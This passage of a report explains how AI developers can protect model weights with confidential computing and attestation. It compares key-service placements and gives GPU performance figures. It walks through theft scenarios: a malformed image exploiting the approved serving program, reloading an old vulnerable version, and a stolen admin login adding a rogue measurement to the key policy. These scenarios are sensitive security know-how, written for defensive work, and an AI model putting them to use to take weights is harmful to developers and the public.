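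On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The statement names no algorithms, so readers can't tell whether the weaknesses affect attestation signatures or the public-key encryption that AWS and Azure use to return keys to a verified machine.

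Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems earlier. But an AI developer can't replace every signature in an attestation itself, because Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and the cloud providers produce them. It can ask these companies which algorithms they use and when they will switch.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that a thief can copy encrypted weights now and keep them until someone finds a way to decrypt them. The damage would depend on how long that took, since models lose much of their value as better ones appear.

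### A flaw in the approved program

Even perfect hardware would not stop someone from exploiting a flaw in the approved program.

Suppose a developer approves version 12 of its serving program, which loads the weights and answers users. The program's measurement begins with 4c1e. A server starts the program, reports that measurement, and receives the data key. The program then decrypts the weights and accepts requests, some of which include pictures.

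An attacker then sends a damaged picture file. The file exploits a flaw in the library that opens pictures and makes the program run the attacker's code. That code has the same access to memory as the rest of the program, including the unencrypted weights. If the key service requests a new attestation, the server will correctly report 4c1e again, because version 12 is the program it loaded.

The attacker hasn't used a credential, so nothing unusual appears in the key service's log. The developer may also find it harder to see what is happening on the server, because a trusted execution environment turns off tools that inspect a running program. This prevents an operator from misusing them to read the program's memory, but it also takes them away from the developer's security staff. An egress limit is then the main obstacle to copying the weights out.

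Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the approved program as small as possible by starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries it needs. They think a well-designed loader could serve many models and seldom need changes. That seems optimistic for a large developer, whose serving software includes big libraries such as PyTorch and changes often to improve speed.

A developer could reduce the risk by opening pictures and other complicated files in a separate program that has no access to the weights, and passing only a simple stream of numbers to the program that holds them. An attacker could still exploit the flaw in the picture library, but doing so would no longer give direct access to the weights.

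After finding the flaw, the developer releases version 13 and has to remove 4c1e from the key policy. If it forgets, a thief who can start servers in the developer's account could start version 12, send it the same damaged picture and get the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

### A new entry on the approved list

An attacker with the right administrator's credential doesn't need to exploit a flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a thief who takes over a developer's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in S3 and makes a simple change to the key policy that lets him decrypt them.

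He could do this more quietly by leaving the attestation rule in place. Suppose he writes a small program that loads the weights and sends them to his own computer. He builds an image containing this program, and its measurement begins with 9d07. He then edits the list in the key policy:

Approved before: 4c1e…

Approved after: 4c1e…, 9d07…

He starts a server from his image under data-reader's role. The hardware reports 9d07, and the key service finds 9d07 on the list and sends the server the data key. Every part of the attestation has worked correctly, so a search of the log for decryptions without attestation would find nothing. The change to the policy would look like an ordinary software release.

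With attestation, whoever controls the list of approved software measurements decides who may read the weights. If the same administrator can edit the list, start servers and read the bucket, one stolen login is again enough to steal the weights. The people who run the servers therefore still need to be separate from those who approve software, and a second person needs to confirm each new measurement.

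The second person also needs a way to judge what he is approving, because a measurement is a string of characters and he can't tell from it whether the image is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who builds the same source code gets the same image. The second team can read the code, build the image on its own computers and compare the measurements. If a thief has slipped extra code into the first team's build system, the measurements will differ.

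This check takes work, and a team that ships several versions a week will be tempted to skip it. It also fails if both teams use the same compromised compiler or library. Still, it is better than having the second approver click a button without checking anything.

### Where to put the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the service that releases the key.

| Location of the key service | What a thief with the cloud administrator's login can do | Main difficulty |
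|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service, in the same account | Change the policy and decrypt the weights | The developer has to trust the provider and its own administrators |
| A machine the developer controls outside the cloud account | Copy only ciphertext, unless he also gets into that machine | The developer has to secure the machine and check attestations correctly |
| Inside the trusted execution environment | Copy only ciphertext, unless the program there has a flaw | The key has to survive a restart |

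They write that the second arrangement eliminates the risk of a thief editing the policy. That holds if the thief has stolen only the cloud administrator's login, but a thief with the login of whoever administers the developer's own machine could still edit it. The arrangement works because the two logins belong to different people, which the developer could also achieve with a separate cloud account.

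RAND's two highest levels effectively require the third arrangement, in which the key never leaves the protected environment. The developer must still eventually update the program that holds the key. The old version then has to transfer the key to the new one, and someone has to decide which new version qualifies. This arrangement therefore still needs an approved list, though the list is shorter and changes less often.

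For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server has to load the weights. This would suit a model that a few researchers use occasionally, but a public service restarts servers at all hours, so its key service would rarely be offline.

A developer could give testers one administrator's login at a time and ask them to obtain a readable copy of the weights, which would show how much one stolen login would expose.

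### The cost in speed

Encrypting data on its way to and between chips takes time. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran each job with and without protection on one server with an Intel processor and eight B200s, a recent NVIDIA chip.

| Job | GPUs | Slowdown with protection |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests with Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 34 to 39% |
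| Answering requests with Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 | About 1% |
| Answering requests with MiniMax-M2.7, modified software | 4 | 1.5% |
| Answering requests with MiniMax-M2.7, modified software | 8 | About 3% |
| Training a 43-billion-weight model made of separate experts | 8 | 11% |
| Training a 41-billion-weight model with 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% |
| Training the same model with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |

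The large loss in the first row comes mostly from software. In confidential mode, each instruction from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. One widely used serving program sends about 185 instructions for each step of an answer:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

Without protection, the whole step took 4.5 milliseconds, so the delay lengthened it by about 50%. Engineers can avoid most of the delay by sending the instructions together and keeping the GPU busy while it returns each result. Asad and Grunseid made these changes themselves, and the standard serving programs did not yet include them.

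Protecting traffic between GPUs causes a larger slowdown, which software can't remove. The slowdown matters little when a model writes long answers. With MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion weights, performance fell by about 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens and about 1 percent for answers of 2,048. Training slows more because the GPUs constantly exchange results. If a training run takes 90 days without protection, a 13 percent slowdown adds almost 12 days, and a 24 percent slowdown adds more than three weeks.

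Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in finding small slowdowns, but they also report and explain their bad results. Their best figures are somewhat lower than the 4 to 8 percent that Chrapek and colleagues measured on the older H100. When a model is answering users, the slowdown is no longer a good reason for a well-funded developer to reject confidential computing. However, a developer that turns it on without changing its software could still lose a third of its capacity.

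### Models that need more than one server

All these measurements come from a single server, which is too small for some of the largest models. Each B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight hold:

8 × 183 = 1,464 gigabytes

A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes, so they don't fit on one server. At one byte each, they fit with some room left for working memory. A larger model, or one kept at full precision, needs a second server.

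Servers in a large AI cluster normally move data straight from the network into GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the processor's memory, where one processor core per GPU encrypts it at about 10 gigabytes per second. They did not measure how much this slows a job that runs on several servers. The slowdown could range from small to severe, depending on how much data the model exchanges between servers.

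A frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs on many servers, so the 10 to 13 percent figure should not be applied to it. A coming standard called TDISP would let a GPU and a network card exchange data directly inside the protected environment. Asad and Grunseid expect it to remove the detour, but the hardware and drivers they tested did not support it. A paired test on a few hundred GPUs would provide better evidence about frontier training than further refinement of tests on eight GPUs.

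Confidential mode also disables the usual tools for timing individual GPU operations, because their measurements could reveal protected data. Engineers use those tools to make new models run faster, so a developer might protect its finished models but leave early research on ordinary machines, where a stolen credential would still expose the experimental weights.

### Support on different chips

NVIDIA's confidential mode works on its Hopper and Blackwell chips, which include the H100 and the B200. Blackwell also encrypts the links between GPUs in the same server.

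Developers also use chips other than NVIDIA's, such as the Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips that Anthropic uses. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect weights on any accelerator. If the chip supports confidential computing natively, it can attest itself and decrypt what it receives. Otherwise, the developer can attach the chip to a protected virtual machine and make sure nothing else can reach it.

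The second method is weaker because the weights travel to the chip unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it "is not airtight". The chip still needs its own memory protection and a way to turn off debugging. The developer can also treat the whole virtual machine as the protected environment, which automatically includes any attached chip but requires trusting the entire operating system.

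A developer planning to use TPUs or Trainium should therefore check whether the chip itself signs an attestation or the attestation covers only the server around it. The developer should also measure speed on those chips, because Asad and Grunseid's figures apply only to NVIDIA's.

### From OpenAI's proposal to working services

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed giving each GPU its own cryptographic identity. A developer could then encrypt its weights so that only authorized parties' GPUs could decrypt them. OpenAI called the technology nascent and wrote that its success was "far from given".

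This goes further than NVIDIA's current design, in which the processor receives the key, decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU. If only the GPU could decrypt the weights, a thief who broke the protection of an Intel or AMD processor would still find only ciphertext. A report borrowed from another computer's GPU wouldn't help, because only that other GPU could decrypt the weights. The developer would have to trust the GPU instead, and OpenAI warned against assuming that GPUs lack the flaws researchers had found in processors.

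OpenAI also wanted data centers with strict physical security, two-person rules, and ways to cut off or wipe a site after a suspected break-in. These measures would make up for some of what the chipmakers leave out. OpenAI's later statement, *Security on the path to AGI*, lists "cryptographic protections" among the safeguards for its growing infrastructure, but that phrase is too general to show whether OpenAI has built what it proposed.

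Pattern Labs and Anthropic's June 2025 paper is a more detailed plan for running finished models, but it does not say that Anthropic runs Claude this way. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that AI companies will adopt such systems because the same protection covers both users' messages and the company's weights.

Services have first used these protections for users' messages. *Confidential Computing Primer*, from the AI developer Cohere, describes Model Vault Encrypted, in which Cohere runs models on protected processors and GPUs and Intel's service checks the attestations. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the goal is to prevent everyone involved in running the service, including Cohere, from reading customers' prompts and responses. Meta's Private Processing, which handles WhatsApp messages, is also in use. It is one of the systems affected by the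 diversion flaw that Sardar's group found.

These services are good evidence that companies can run AI models on verified machines for real customers. They are weaker evidence that the weights are safe from theft, because a company can protect every message and still keep a readable copy of the weights in an ordinary storage bucket. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup can defeat the system, and that training outside a protected environment leaves readable weights behind. They suggest either destroying the readable copy once the encrypted one is ready, or doing the final training inside the protected environment so that no readable copy ever exists outside it.
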